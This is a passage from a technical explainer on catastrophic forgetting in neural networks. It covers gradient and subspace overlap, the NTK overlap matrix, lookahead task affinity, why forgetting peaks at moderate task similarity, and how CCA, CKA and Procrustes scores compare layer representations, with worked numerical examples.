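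That overlap is slightly less than chance, because random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d, which is 2/3 here. Any two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space also share a line, so their smallest principal angle is always 0°. In a large network r/d can be tiny, so even an overlap of 0.1 may be far above chance.

Unlike the gradient cosine, subspace overlap has no sign. If g_B = −g_A, the cosine is −1 but the overlap is 1, the same as for identical gradients. High overlap can therefore be a reason to protect an old task or a reason to reuse what the network learned from it. Störk trained the last layer of a network on digits at five rotations, one after another. The overlap between pairs of these tasks averaged 0.68. Three ways of training gave different results:

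| Training method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Remove the part of each gradient inside any earlier task's subspace | 68.4 | −0.7 |
| Remove that part only for earlier tasks with an overlap below 0.65 | 77.1 | 0.2 |

Protecting every earlier task prevented forgetting but also kept the network from reusing directions that would have helped it. Letting the network share directions between only the most similar tasks gave the best accuracy.

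### The tangent-kernel overlap matrix

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for forgetting that includes principal angles. The formula assumes the linear behavior that very wide networks approach. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output, rather than its loss, on input x. The dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) measures how strongly training on x′ changes the output on x. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the function that gives this dot product for every pair of inputs.

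Stack the vectors φ(x) for all of A's inputs as the rows of a matrix, and factor it as U_A S_A V_Aᵀ (the singular value decomposition). The columns of V_A are the weight directions that affect A's outputs, and S_A contains their strengths. The same factorization for B gives U_B, S_B and V_B. The NTK overlap matrix is

O = V_AᵀV_B,

and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. After the network has learned A and then B, the sum of the squared changes in its outputs on A is

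‖S_A O M r‖².

Here r lists the differences between B's targets and the network's outputs on B before it trains on B. The matrix M = S_B(S_B² + λI)⁻¹U_Bᵀ turns these differences into weight changes along B's directions, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on weight changes. Doan and colleagues call this sum "forgetting". If the network had learned A perfectly before training on B, the sum equals the rise in squared error on A.

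In the two-weight example with λ = 0, we have S_A = 1, O = cos 60° = 0.5 and M = 1. After learning A, the network outputs 0.5 on B's input, so r = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The formula gives (0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.0625, which matches the result from training on B.

The formula also gives an upper limit on forgetting, s₁² cos²θ₁ ‖Mr‖², where s₁ is the largest entry of S_A and θ₁ is the smallest principal angle. Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows as two tasks align, which follows only if the other factors stay the same. Identical tasks align completely, but r is zero, so the network forgets nothing. More similar tasks often leave less to learn, so forgetting can be greatest between moderately similar tasks.

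In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) used a closely related formula to predict, before training on B, how that training would change each output on A. When they trained only the last layer of two large pretrained image models, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction. In smaller networks on two image benchmarks, the cosine between them was above 0.99.

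They also tested a simpler measure that leaves out r and uses only the overall size of the kernel between the two tasks' inputs. Its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.88 on pairs of digit-recognition tasks. With a convolutional network on small color photographs, the correlation was only 0.36 and not quite statistically significant. They attribute the drop to the convolutional network behaving less linearly.

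Another of their experiments shows that r, what B still has to learn, largely determines which of A's outputs change. On the digit tasks, they described the change in A's outputs as a combination of 500 directions, and four of these accounted for 90% of the squared change. When they kept the kernels the same but replaced r with a random list of the same length, reaching 90% took 217 directions.

### Weak predictions in pretrained models

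Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested principal angles in models trained with LoRA. The proposed law is

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ₁) + β,

with α and β fitted to the data. On artificial tasks with chosen angles, 1 − cos²θ₁ had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting. An image model learned ten groups of ten photograph classes in sequence, and there the correlation was 0.525 when Steele compared angles layer by layer. It was positive in six of the seven layers. A simple comparison of task pairs gave a correlation of −0.507 between angle and forgetting.

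Steele calls 1 − cos²θ₁ the interference term, but it is 0 when the subspaces are aligned and 1 when they are at right angles. A positive correlation in the layer-wise result therefore means that the model forgot more when the subspaces were further apart. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the limit derived by Doan and colleagues, all else being equal. Steele's derivation doesn't determine the sign of the correlation, which comes from the fit.

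Steele attributes the conflicting correlations to a confound, task difficulty. Pretrained features can make certain tasks both close in angle and easy to learn, so comparing pairs of tasks can't separate the effects of angle and difficulty. This is a reasonable concern, but the explanation doesn't match the sign of the observed correlation. If tasks at small angles were easier and the model forgot them less, forgetting would rise with the angle, but in the pairwise comparison it fell. Difficulty could explain that only if the tasks at large angles were easier.

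There are also too few data to decide between the two signs. Steele had 8 to 10 pairs of tasks, and notes that with 8 pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The agreement between six layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the layers belong to the same models and share the same forgetting scores. A test of O-LoRA, which is meant to keep the subspaces of different tasks at right angles, doesn't help much either. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with ordinary LoRA, but the average angle was about 60° with both, so the test hardly varied the angle.

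Subspace measures also have trouble when a task depends on too many directions. A few directions can be enough for simple image tasks. Störk found that each of five two-digit classification tasks occupied about two dimensions of a 300-dimensional feature space, and protecting those directions reduced forgetting from 4.0 to 0.3 percentage points. In the language model Pythia-410m, however, capturing 80% of the interference energy (a measure of how much movement in each feature direction would damage the old task) took at least 285 of 1,024 dimensions at every layer. Protecting a low-rank subspace failed, even when it contained the old task's most important directions. A score based on a few principal directions would miss most of the ways a new text domain could interfere with an old one.

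Hidekel and Raviv's finding that a few directions account for most of the forgetting is compatible with this, because they counted the output changes caused by one new task, whereas Störk's 285 dimensions describe what the old task depends on, whatever the new task. The protection that worked in their experiments also acted on outputs. On five digit tasks sharing one output layer, penalizing changes in the main output directions reduced the average drop in accuracy from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points. EWC, which acts on weights, left it at 99.5.

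### Lookahead affinity: trying the step

Instead of predicting the effect of a step on B, one can take the step and measure A's loss. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, define the affinity of B for A as

Z(B→A) = 1 − L_A(w − ηg_B) / L_A(w).

In a network that also has separate weights for each task, the step on B changes only the shared weights. A score of 0.1 means the step lowered A's loss by 10%, and a negative score means it raised A's loss. The measurement includes the effect of curvature, which the first-order formula leaves out.

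Affinity can differ between the two directions even though g_A·g_B is the same in both. Suppose B's target in the two-weight example is 2 instead of 1, and both weights are zero. With η = 0.1, the first-order formula predicts that a step on either task will lower the other's loss by 0.4. A's loss actually falls by 0.36 and B's by 0.39. But A's loss starts at 1 and B's at 4, so the affinity is 0.36 from B to A and about 0.10 from A to B.

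Fifty and colleagues trained one network on all their tasks, averaged the affinities over training and used them to decide which tasks should share a network. On Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor scenes with many kinds of labels, this reduced test loss by 10.0% compared with training all the tasks together, and it chose groups 11.6 times faster than a leading earlier method. These results are better evidence that the measure is useful in practice than a correlation with forgetting, although they concern joint training.

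High affinity doesn't guarantee that two tasks will train well together, and Fifty and colleagues describe counterexamples with simple quadratic losses. They prove that the partner with higher affinity will reduce A's loss more in the next joint step, but only under certain conditions. The curvature of A's loss must lie between two positive values, α and β, the step size must be at most 1/β, and all the gradients must have the same length. The cosine between A's gradient and that of the lower-affinity task must also be no more than

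(η/4) × αβ/(β − α) − 1.

The paper calls these conditions fairly mild, but if the largest curvature is only twice the smallest, the limit on the cosine is −0.75 even at the largest permitted step size. The proof then covers only cases where the rejected task strongly conflicts with A, so the method's success on real images is mostly an empirical result.

Trial steps also take a lot of computation, because the network has to return to its old weights after each one. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) calls tracking lookahead affinity throughout training impractical and tracks an approximation instead. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) returns to a first-order score, multiplying A's gradient by the weight change that B produced and dividing by A's loss. The score varies so much between steps that it has to be averaged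 over training, and even the average may differ in scale from the eventual gain.

### Gradient conflict and multitask results

The first-order formula applies to the loss on the data that produced the gradients. In joint training, people usually care about accuracy on new data, which gradient conflict has predicted poorly. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied one joint training step to a partly trained image network and measured the effect on held-out images. Gradient cosine was not strongly correlated with the benefit of the extra tasks, which sometimes did more harm when the gradients agreed closely.

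Their explanation is that conflict can slow learning on the training data while reducing overfitting. They found a similar pattern after replacing the extra tasks with a penalty on large weights, a common way to improve performance on new data. This penalty's gradient can conflict with the main task's gradient and still help the network.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* They trained each network to recognize classes from one of three categories of photographs, along with classes from a varying set of other categories. When the tasks' gradients conflicted more, training was worse by several measures. For example, the loss rose more sharply around the current weights. But conflict had little or no correlation with test accuracy, and for fish, the set of extra tasks with the most conflict gave the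 best accuracy.

One weakness of this test is that its measure of conflict partly depends on the number of tasks. Mueller and colleagues took the cosine between the main task's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, including its own. If all the gradients were the same length and at right angles to each other, this cosine would be 0.71 with 2 tasks and 0.22 with 20, even though no two tasks conflicted. Even so, they cite two earlier studies in which training methods designed to reduce conflict did not consistently improve on simply adding the gradients.

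Training on one task can also hurt another even when their gradients hardly conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity had an average cosine of −0.0002. Yet joint training made hardness predictions worse, and increasing the resistivity examples from 5,000 to 25,000 lowered the R² for hardness, the share of variance explained, from 0.866 to 0.756. The amount of training on resistivity evidently mattered in a way that the average cosine didn't capture.

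A possible defense of gradient measures is that conflict matters only at some step sizes and in networks with too little capacity. Step size can change the outcome. At the weights (0.9, 0) in the two-weight example, with both targets equal to 1, A's loss is 0.01 and the gradient cosine is 0.5. A step on B with η = 0.1 lowers A's loss to 0.002. A step with η = 0.5, which learns B completely, overshoots A's solution and raises A's loss to 0.031, even though the gradient cosine is positive.

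Jiang and colleagues found some evidence for this in real networks by varying the weight given to the extra tasks, which controls how far those tasks move the network at each step. When the main task was classifying paintings, a small weight helped and a large one hurt. When the main task was classifying quick drawings, the extra tasks hurt at every weight tested. Choosing the step size carefully can therefore avoid some negative transfer, but not all of it.

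Capacity determines whether a conflict can disappear by the end of training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and two tasks use the same input, 1, but have targets of 1 and 2. Joint training with squared error settles at w = 1.5, where each loss is 0.25 and the gradients are 1 and −1, so the conflict is permanent. If the input also includes a number that is 0 for one task and 1 for the other, a second weight lets the network fit both tasks, and both gradients vanish at the solution. A conflict seen partway through training could be of either kind.

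Störk demonstrates a sharp capacity limit in a linear version of this problem. If each task needs r directions, a network with d directions can keep the tasks separate until it has learned d/r of them. With two directions per task and 40 in total, interference becomes unavoidable after 20 tasks. Large language models may often be below such a limit, since *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training.

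Enough capacity doesn't prevent a network from forgetting earlier tasks when it is trained on several in sequence. When Störk trained language models on four kinds of text in turn, the loss on earlier kinds rose by 0.16 to 0.40 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Incompatibility between the kinds of text could explain at most 0.005 of this. Changing which weight updates the training allowed, without enlarging the model, reduced forgetting by a third to a half.

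## Why forgetting is often worst when tasks are moderately similar

Fisher overlap, gradient cosines and principal angles all measure how much two tasks depend on the same weights. Many networks forget the first task most when the two tasks are moderately similar, so forgetting doesn't steadily rise or fall with overlap. Even the two-weight network shows why.

### Two effects of one angle

Let w\*₁ and w\*₂ be the entries of w\*, the weights that solve both tasks. Training on task A moves the weights from zero to the nearest solution of A, which is (w\*₁, 0). On B's input, (cos θ, sin θ), the target is w\*₁ cos θ + w\*₂ sin θ, but the network outputs only w\*₁ cos θ, so its error is w\*₂ sin θ. Gradient descent removes this error by adding w\*₂ sin θ times B's input to the weights. That changes the first weight, and with it the output on A, by w\*₂ sin θ cos θ. The loss on A is then

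w\*₂² cos²θ·sin²θ.

The targets determine w\*₂. If w\* has a length of at most 1, the worst case is w\* = (0, 1), and forgetting is cos²θ·sin²θ. (In the earlier example with both targets equal to 1 and an angle of 60°, w\*₂² is 1/3, which gives 0.0625 as before.)

| Angle between the inputs | Overlap, cos θ | Error left on B, sin θ | Worst-case forgetting of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
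| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.1875 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sine is how much the network still has to learn about B, and the cosine is how much of that correction carries over to A. They correspond to r and O in the tangent-kernel formula. Forgetting is small when the tasks are very similar, because there is little left to learn, and when they are very different, because little of the correction carries over to A. Overlaps of 0.87 and 0.50 give the same forgetting, so even in this network forgetting doesn't consistently rise or fall with overlap.

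Evron and colleagues prove the general result for linear models whose tasks have many inputs, again assuming that some weights solve both tasks. For suitably scaled inputs, the worst-case forgetting of the first task is the largest value of cos²θᵢ·sin²θᵢ among the principal angles θᵢ. Forgetting is zero for every possible choice of targets only if each principal angle is exactly 0° or 90°.

Any score that averages over the principal angles can be the same for two pairs of tasks that differ greatly in forgetting. If two tasks have principal angles of 0° and 90°, their normalized subspace overlap is 0.5 and the model forgets nothing. If both angles are 45°, the overlap is also 0.5, but worst-case forgetting is at its maximum.

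The angle that causes the most forgetting also depends on how often the model returns to the tasks. After n rounds of training on A then B, the worst-case loss on A is (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹·sin²θ. This loss peaks at 45° after one round, at 30° after two and at about 18° after five, while the peak falls from 0.25 to 0.105 and then to 0.039. When the tasks are nearly identical, the first round causes little forgetting, but each further round reverses little of it. Doan and colleagues concluded that forgetting grows as tasks align. Evron and colleagues attribute this conclusion to a loose upper bound and find that it can hold only after several rounds.

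### Animals and vehicles

The pattern had appeared in image networks two years before this proof. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with results that seemed to contradict each other.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, and then learned either another pair of animals or a pair of vehicles. It forgot less when the second pair was also animals. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes together, for example deer, dogs, ships and trucks. When it then learned to tell cats from horses, its performance on deer and dogs suffered more than its performance on ships and trucks. So similarity protected the old task in one experiment and harmed it in the other. (The pattern was not perfect. In one type of network,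 trucks behaved like animals.)

Ramasesh and colleagues explain both results with a single curve, in which forgetting is greatest at intermediate similarity. A network trained only on deer and dogs has not had to represent animals and vehicles differently, so it represents every new task as fairly similar to the old one, and the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. Training on all four classes forces the network to separate animals from vehicles, so its representations of vehicles differ enough from those of the new animals that learning the animals does not damage its performance on vehicles. In the two-weight network, this would be like comparing angles of 15° and 40° in one experiment and 50° and 85° in the other.

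An explanation like this can fit almost any pair of results unless someone varies the similarity directly, so they ran two further tests. They first added a third category, "other", to the initial training, using images from the remaining classes. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. They then built a series of second tasks by blending each image and label from the original task with an image and label from a dissimilar one. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. The second test is more direct, but blending changes the inputs and targets together, and a blend weighted toward the old images also gives the network some practice on the old task.

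Their theoretical argument uses a simplified network that learns the first task normally and then keeps all its layers fixed except the last. The fixed layers turn each input into a list of features. For one training step of size η on the second task, the change in the output f on an old input x obeys

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Θ(x) lists the dot products between the features of x and those of each new training input, and ∂L/∂f lists how fast the loss on each new input changes with the network's output. These correspond to the cosine and sine of the two-weight example. If the features do not overlap, the right-hand side is zero and the network can't forget. In an experiment that artificially rotated the second task's features to be orthogonal to the first task's, the network forgot nothing even though the last layer's weights still changed a great deal, so a large change in the weights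 is not evidence of forgetting.

They fixed the earlier layers because they had also found that most of the damage occurs near the output. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three common types of image network on one and then the other. The early layers changed little and the later ones changed a lot, as measured by centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for activity that the next section defines. Resetting the later layers to their old values restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of early layers restored much less.

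The network often still contained the information needed for the first task after forgetting. In one of the three networks, a ResNet, accuracy on the first task fell from 77% to 59%. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations after forgetting reached 76%, compared with 42% for one trained on the activations of an untrained network. Much of the forgetting may therefore come from a mismatch between features that are still usable and later layers that no longer process them correctly.

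### Two teachers and one student

Photographs don't come with an exact measure of similarity, so Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) used networks to define the tasks in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*. Each task has a teacher, a fixed network with random weights whose outputs a student network learns to reproduce. In the simplest version, each of two teachers has one hidden unit and the student has two. The student uses the same input weights for both tasks but has separate output weights for each, so it has enough capacity to learn both teachers perfectly.

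The similarity V is the cosine between the two teachers' input weights. Both tasks draw their inputs from the same random distribution, so only the functions differ, whereas in the two-weight example the inputs differ. Forgetting was still greatest at intermediate V, as in that example.

The amount of forgetting also depends on when it is measured. A student that switched between identical teachers forgot quickly at first, then recovered most of what it had lost. The new output weights start untrained, which probably disturbs the shared input weights until the output weights have adapted. Ramasesh and colleagues found that image networks forgot less if the new output layer trained alone for a few passes first, which supports this explanation. With orthogonal teachers, the student began to forget only after a while. Two researchers who stopped the same experiment at different times could therefore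 disagree about which tasks interfere.

Similar teachers improved transfer to the second task at first, but in the long run only students whose teachers were close to orthogonal learned that task almost perfectly. The others got stuck, even though a student starting from random weights would have learned it easily.

Lee and colleagues then used simulations of networks with hundreds of hidden units to separate two kinds of task similarity. Tasks have similar features if they need the same information from the input, and similar readouts if they combine their features in the same way. For example, a network could use the same features with different readouts to classify digits as odd or even and to classify them as above 4 or not. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout.

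When they held one kind of similarity fixed and varied the other, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. The safest combination again depended on the timing. The highest level of forgetting reached at any time was lowest with orthogonal features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. A single similarity score would combine features and readouts that have different effects. (The paper cites Ramasesh and colleagues as finding that layers near the input are more responsible for forgetting, but they found the opposite.)

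A follow-up paper offers a mechanism at the level of single units. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, observed that after learning the first teacher, the student relied almost entirely on one of its two hidden units and left the other nearly inactive. It could then learn the second teacher by reusing the active unit, by activating the spare one, or by doing some of each:

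- With identical teachers, it reused the active unit, which ended up close to where it started.
- With orthogonal teachers, it activated the spare unit and barely moved the other.
- With moderately similar teachers, it did both. Turning the active unit partway toward the second teacher helped with the second task and damaged the first.

When the teachers were more similar, the active unit moved faster after the switch, but full reuse would do less damage. Forgetting depends on both the speed and the potential damage, so it peaks at intermediate similarity, much as cos²θ·sin²θ peaks between θ = 0° and 90°.

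They also looked for this trade-off in networks that sorted small images of clothing into two classes. They switched off each hidden unit in turn and recorded how much the error rose. One or two units dominated the first task, and these units generally mattered more to the second task when the tasks were more similar. That fits the account, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it to be universal. In larger networks, the trade-off might involve groups of units instead of single ones.

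In the same experiments, the student did badly at intermediate similarity even when examples from the two teachers alternated. Resetting it to random weights and training it on both teachers gave better results on both tasks than continuing from its solution to the first task. The student therefore had enough capacity for both tasks, but what it had already learned interfered with its further training.

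### How much spare room the peak needs

The spare unit suggests that the peak depends on unused capacity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this dependence in linear models. It starts with any regression task and creates a second one by keeping the targets and randomly rotating the inputs within a fraction α of the dimensions. At α = 0 the tasks are identical, and at α = 1 the rotation affects every dimension.

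If the model has far more weights than the task needs, the worst-case forgetting, averaged over random rotations, is

α²(1 − α)².

The two-weight network gives the same curve if both targets are 1. After learning A, the network outputs cos θ on B's input, so its error is 1 − cos θ and forgetting is cos²θ·(1 − cos θ)². In a high-dimensional space, rotating a random fraction α of the dimensions turns an input so that its cosine with its original direction is about 1 − α. Substituting 1 − α for cos θ gives the formula above. Forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when α is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. The peak is at 60° rather than 45° because the targets now stay fixed while the inputs rotate.

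If the task uses every available dimension, forgetting is 2α, which rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. Such a task has only one solution, so learning B moves the model to B's solution, which is further from A's the more the inputs have rotated. No weights solve both tasks, so part of this forgetting is due to limited capacity.

Goldfarb and colleagues' general formula covers the cases in between. The values below are for models with many weights, scaled so that a model whose weights are all zero has a loss of 1.

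| Share of dimensions the task uses | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In this model, the peak in the middle has already disappeared when the task uses a tenth of the dimensions, so a peak requires far more unused dimensions than used ones. This doesn't conflict with the proof for fixed angles, because a random rotation doesn't fix the angle. In two dimensions, a randomly rotated input ends up on average about 45° from its original direction, which is the worst angle for forgetting. In a thousand dimensions, it almost always ends up close to 90° away.

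To test the idea in neural networks, they shuffled a central square of pixels in MNIST digits, which are 28 pixels wide, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had done, and varied the size of the square. In a network with hidden layers of 400 units, forgetting peaked when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, the peak flattened, and completely shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the match is not complete. In a linear model with no spare capacity, forgetting rises steadily as more pixels are shuffled, and in the small network it did not.

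The number of units is only a rough guide to a network's spare capacity. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their image networks, which changed the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten, but this made very little difference to how much the networks forgot. All of them were large enough to fit their training data perfectly, so they may all have had spare capacity.

### What "similarity" means in each experiment

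Several studies find no peak in the middle. Many of the differences make sense once we ask what the researchers changed to make the tasks less similar. The two-weight network produces four different curves, depending on what varies and what stays fixed:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Forgetting of A | Where it is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the inputs | The shared solution, w\* = (0, 1) | cos²θ·sin²θ | 45° |
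| Angle between the inputs | Both targets, at 1 | cos²θ·(1 − cos θ)² | 60° |
| Angle between the inputs | The error on B after learning A, at 1 | cos²θ | 0° |
| Difference δ between the targets | The inputs, which are identical | δ² | The largest difference |

In the third row, making the inputs more similar no longer reduces how much there is to learn, so forgetting rises with overlap. At 0° the tasks contradict each other, because they require different answers to the same input. The tasks in the last row contradict each other whenever δ isn't zero. This row may explain why the resistor networks in the previous section forgot most when the second task was the opposite of the first.

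Teaching new facts to a language model resembles the third row. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had already known reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

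They then varied the names in invented facts, using realistic place names such as "Bergadena" for some and random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" for others. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With realistic names, forgetting grew sharply as the number of new facts increased. With random identifiers, it stayed close to zero even after a million facts. This is good evidence that the model doesn't forget old facts because it runs out of room, since a million facts about random identifiers take up room too.

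Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an associative memory, a model that stores each fact as a link from a key to a value. Here we can think of the key as the activity that a name produces and the value as the answer. The more a new key overlaps with the old ones, the more the new link disturbs the old answers. Knowing where Milan is doesn't help the model learn where Bergadena is, so a similar key doesn't reduce the amount it has to learn. Such a reduction is what protects very similar tasks in the first two rows of the table.

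EWC and other methods that restrict weight changes did not help much. They left accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%, while penalizing changes in the model's outputs kept it at 91%. Hidekel and Raviv saw a similar difference on digit tasks.

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study online learning, in which the network sees each example only once. They derive upper limits on forgetting that never fall as tasks become less similar. They note that such limits can't capture a peak at moderate similarity, so the theory doesn't contradict the earlier results.

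Their definitions also make a steady rise more likely. They measure dissimilarity as the squared distance between the best weights for each task, and forgetting as the increase in the squared distance from the old task's best weights. In the two-weight network, this measure of forgetting is sin²θ in the worst case. It counts movement in directions that don't affect A, so it is greatest at 90°, even though the loss on A hasn't changed there. Part of their theory also requires each task to have a single best set of weights, which rules out the spare directions that protect dissimilar tasks.

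Their experiments are harder to reconcile with a peak, because they measured accuracy. A network learned six tasks in a row, and the last task was more or less similar to the first. The table shows the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Dissimilarity of the last task | Shuffled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.64 | −22.35 |
| 40% | −4.51 | −23.68 |
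| 100% | −5.46 | −26.53 |

For the digits, dissimilarity is the share of pixels moved to new positions. Goldfarb and colleagues found the peak with squares 16 to 24 pixels wide, which means shuffling about 33% to 73% of the image. Cao and colleagues tested only one value in that range, and the further drop from 40% to 100% is less than one point. A flat curve, or even a small peak between the tested values, would fit these figures about as well as a steady rise.

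The photographs show a clearer rise, but dissimilarity there is the share of the last task's classes that are new. When the last task has the same classes as the first, the network trains on those classes again just before the final test. It also trains on four other tasks between the first and the last, which probably account for much of the 22-point loss that occurs even at 0% dissimilarity.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) found that similarity had no significant independent effect on forgetting in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agents learned to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible, trained on an altered version, and then returned to the original. Across 100 trials at each of three sizes, forgetting varied widely, with differences of up to about 7,000 steps.

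This is weak evidence against a peak. Very similar and very dissimilar pairs were rare, so the ends of the curve are uncertain. The thesis also defines forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved on the old map would count as having forgotten it. More fundamentally, the agents used a table instead of a neural network. The table stored a separate value for each action at each location, and changing one entry doesn't directly alter any other. In terms of the two-weight example, any two entries are either the same or at right angles, so the intermediate angles that cause the peak can't occur.

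## Canonical correlation and centered kernel alignment: comparing patterns of activity

Researchers can compare a network's activity as well as its weights and gradients. The usual scores take two representations, X and Y, each a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Row i of both matrices must come from the same input, or from two versions of it, but X and Y can have different numbers of units. Researchers first center each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column.

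### Five scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the mixture of X's units and the mixture of Y's units whose activations are most strongly correlated across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair, using only mixtures that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If the smaller layer has p units, this gives p correlations, and a common score is their mean,

(ρ₁ + … + ρ_p) / p.

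Canonical correlation analysis measures how well two layers match after the best linear mixing of their units, giving every direction equal weight. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the spaces spanned by the columns of the layers' activation matrices, X and Y.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, keep just enough principal components (perpendicular directions, in order of variance) to explain 99% of the variance in each layer, then average the canonical correlations between the components they kept. SVCCA therefore measures the linear match between the directions with appreciable variance. They argue that the discarded directions are mostly noise. In one image network, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer.

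Projection-weighted CCA, from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean:

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ lists the activations of the i-th mixture of X's units, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The score measures how much of X's activity has a linear match in Y. The weights come only from X, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

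Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two matrices that contain the dot product of every pair of inputs. CKA therefore measures whether the two representations agree on which inputs are alike.

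The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two representations remain after the best rotation or reflection R. Its square is

min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale both matrices so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, which makes the squared distance run from 0 to 2.

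CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map of either layer, including one that stretches some directions far more than others. SVCCA does too, as long as the map doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps. Projection-weighted CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map of Y, but not of X. CKA and the scaled Procrustes distance stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. The case for CCA's broader invariance is that the next layer's weights could undo the map, so the network would compute the same function. Kornblith and colleagues object that such networks train differently, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first.

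### The scores on four inputs

Suppose X and Y have two units each and give these activations on four inputs:

- X: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1)
- Y: (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2)

Y's first unit is always half X's first unit, and its second unit is always twice X's second, so both canonical correlations and all three CCA scores are 1.

For CKA, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 16, and YᵀX has 8 and 8. All the other entries are zero, so

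CKA = (8² + 8²) / (16² + 4²) = 128/272 ≈ 0.47.

The score is low because the representations group the inputs differently. The first input resembles the second in X (their dot product is 3) but the third in Y, and in X its dot product with the third is −3. Before scaling, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 20, so the squared Procrustes distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × (8 + 8)/20 = 0.4.

SVCCA is sensitive to its threshold here. X's first unit has 80% of X's variance, and Y's second unit has 80% of Y's. A threshold of 99% therefore keeps every unit, and the score is 1. A threshold of 75% would keep only those two units, which are uncorrelated, so the score would drop to 0.

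The table adds two other versions of Y. Each keeps one of X's units and replaces the other with an unrelated unit of the same variance.

| How Y differs from X | CCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions, scales swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Smaller direction replaced | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Larger direction replaced | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.6 |

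CCA ranks the first pair as the most similar, CKA ranks the second pair first, and the Procrustes distance puts them level.

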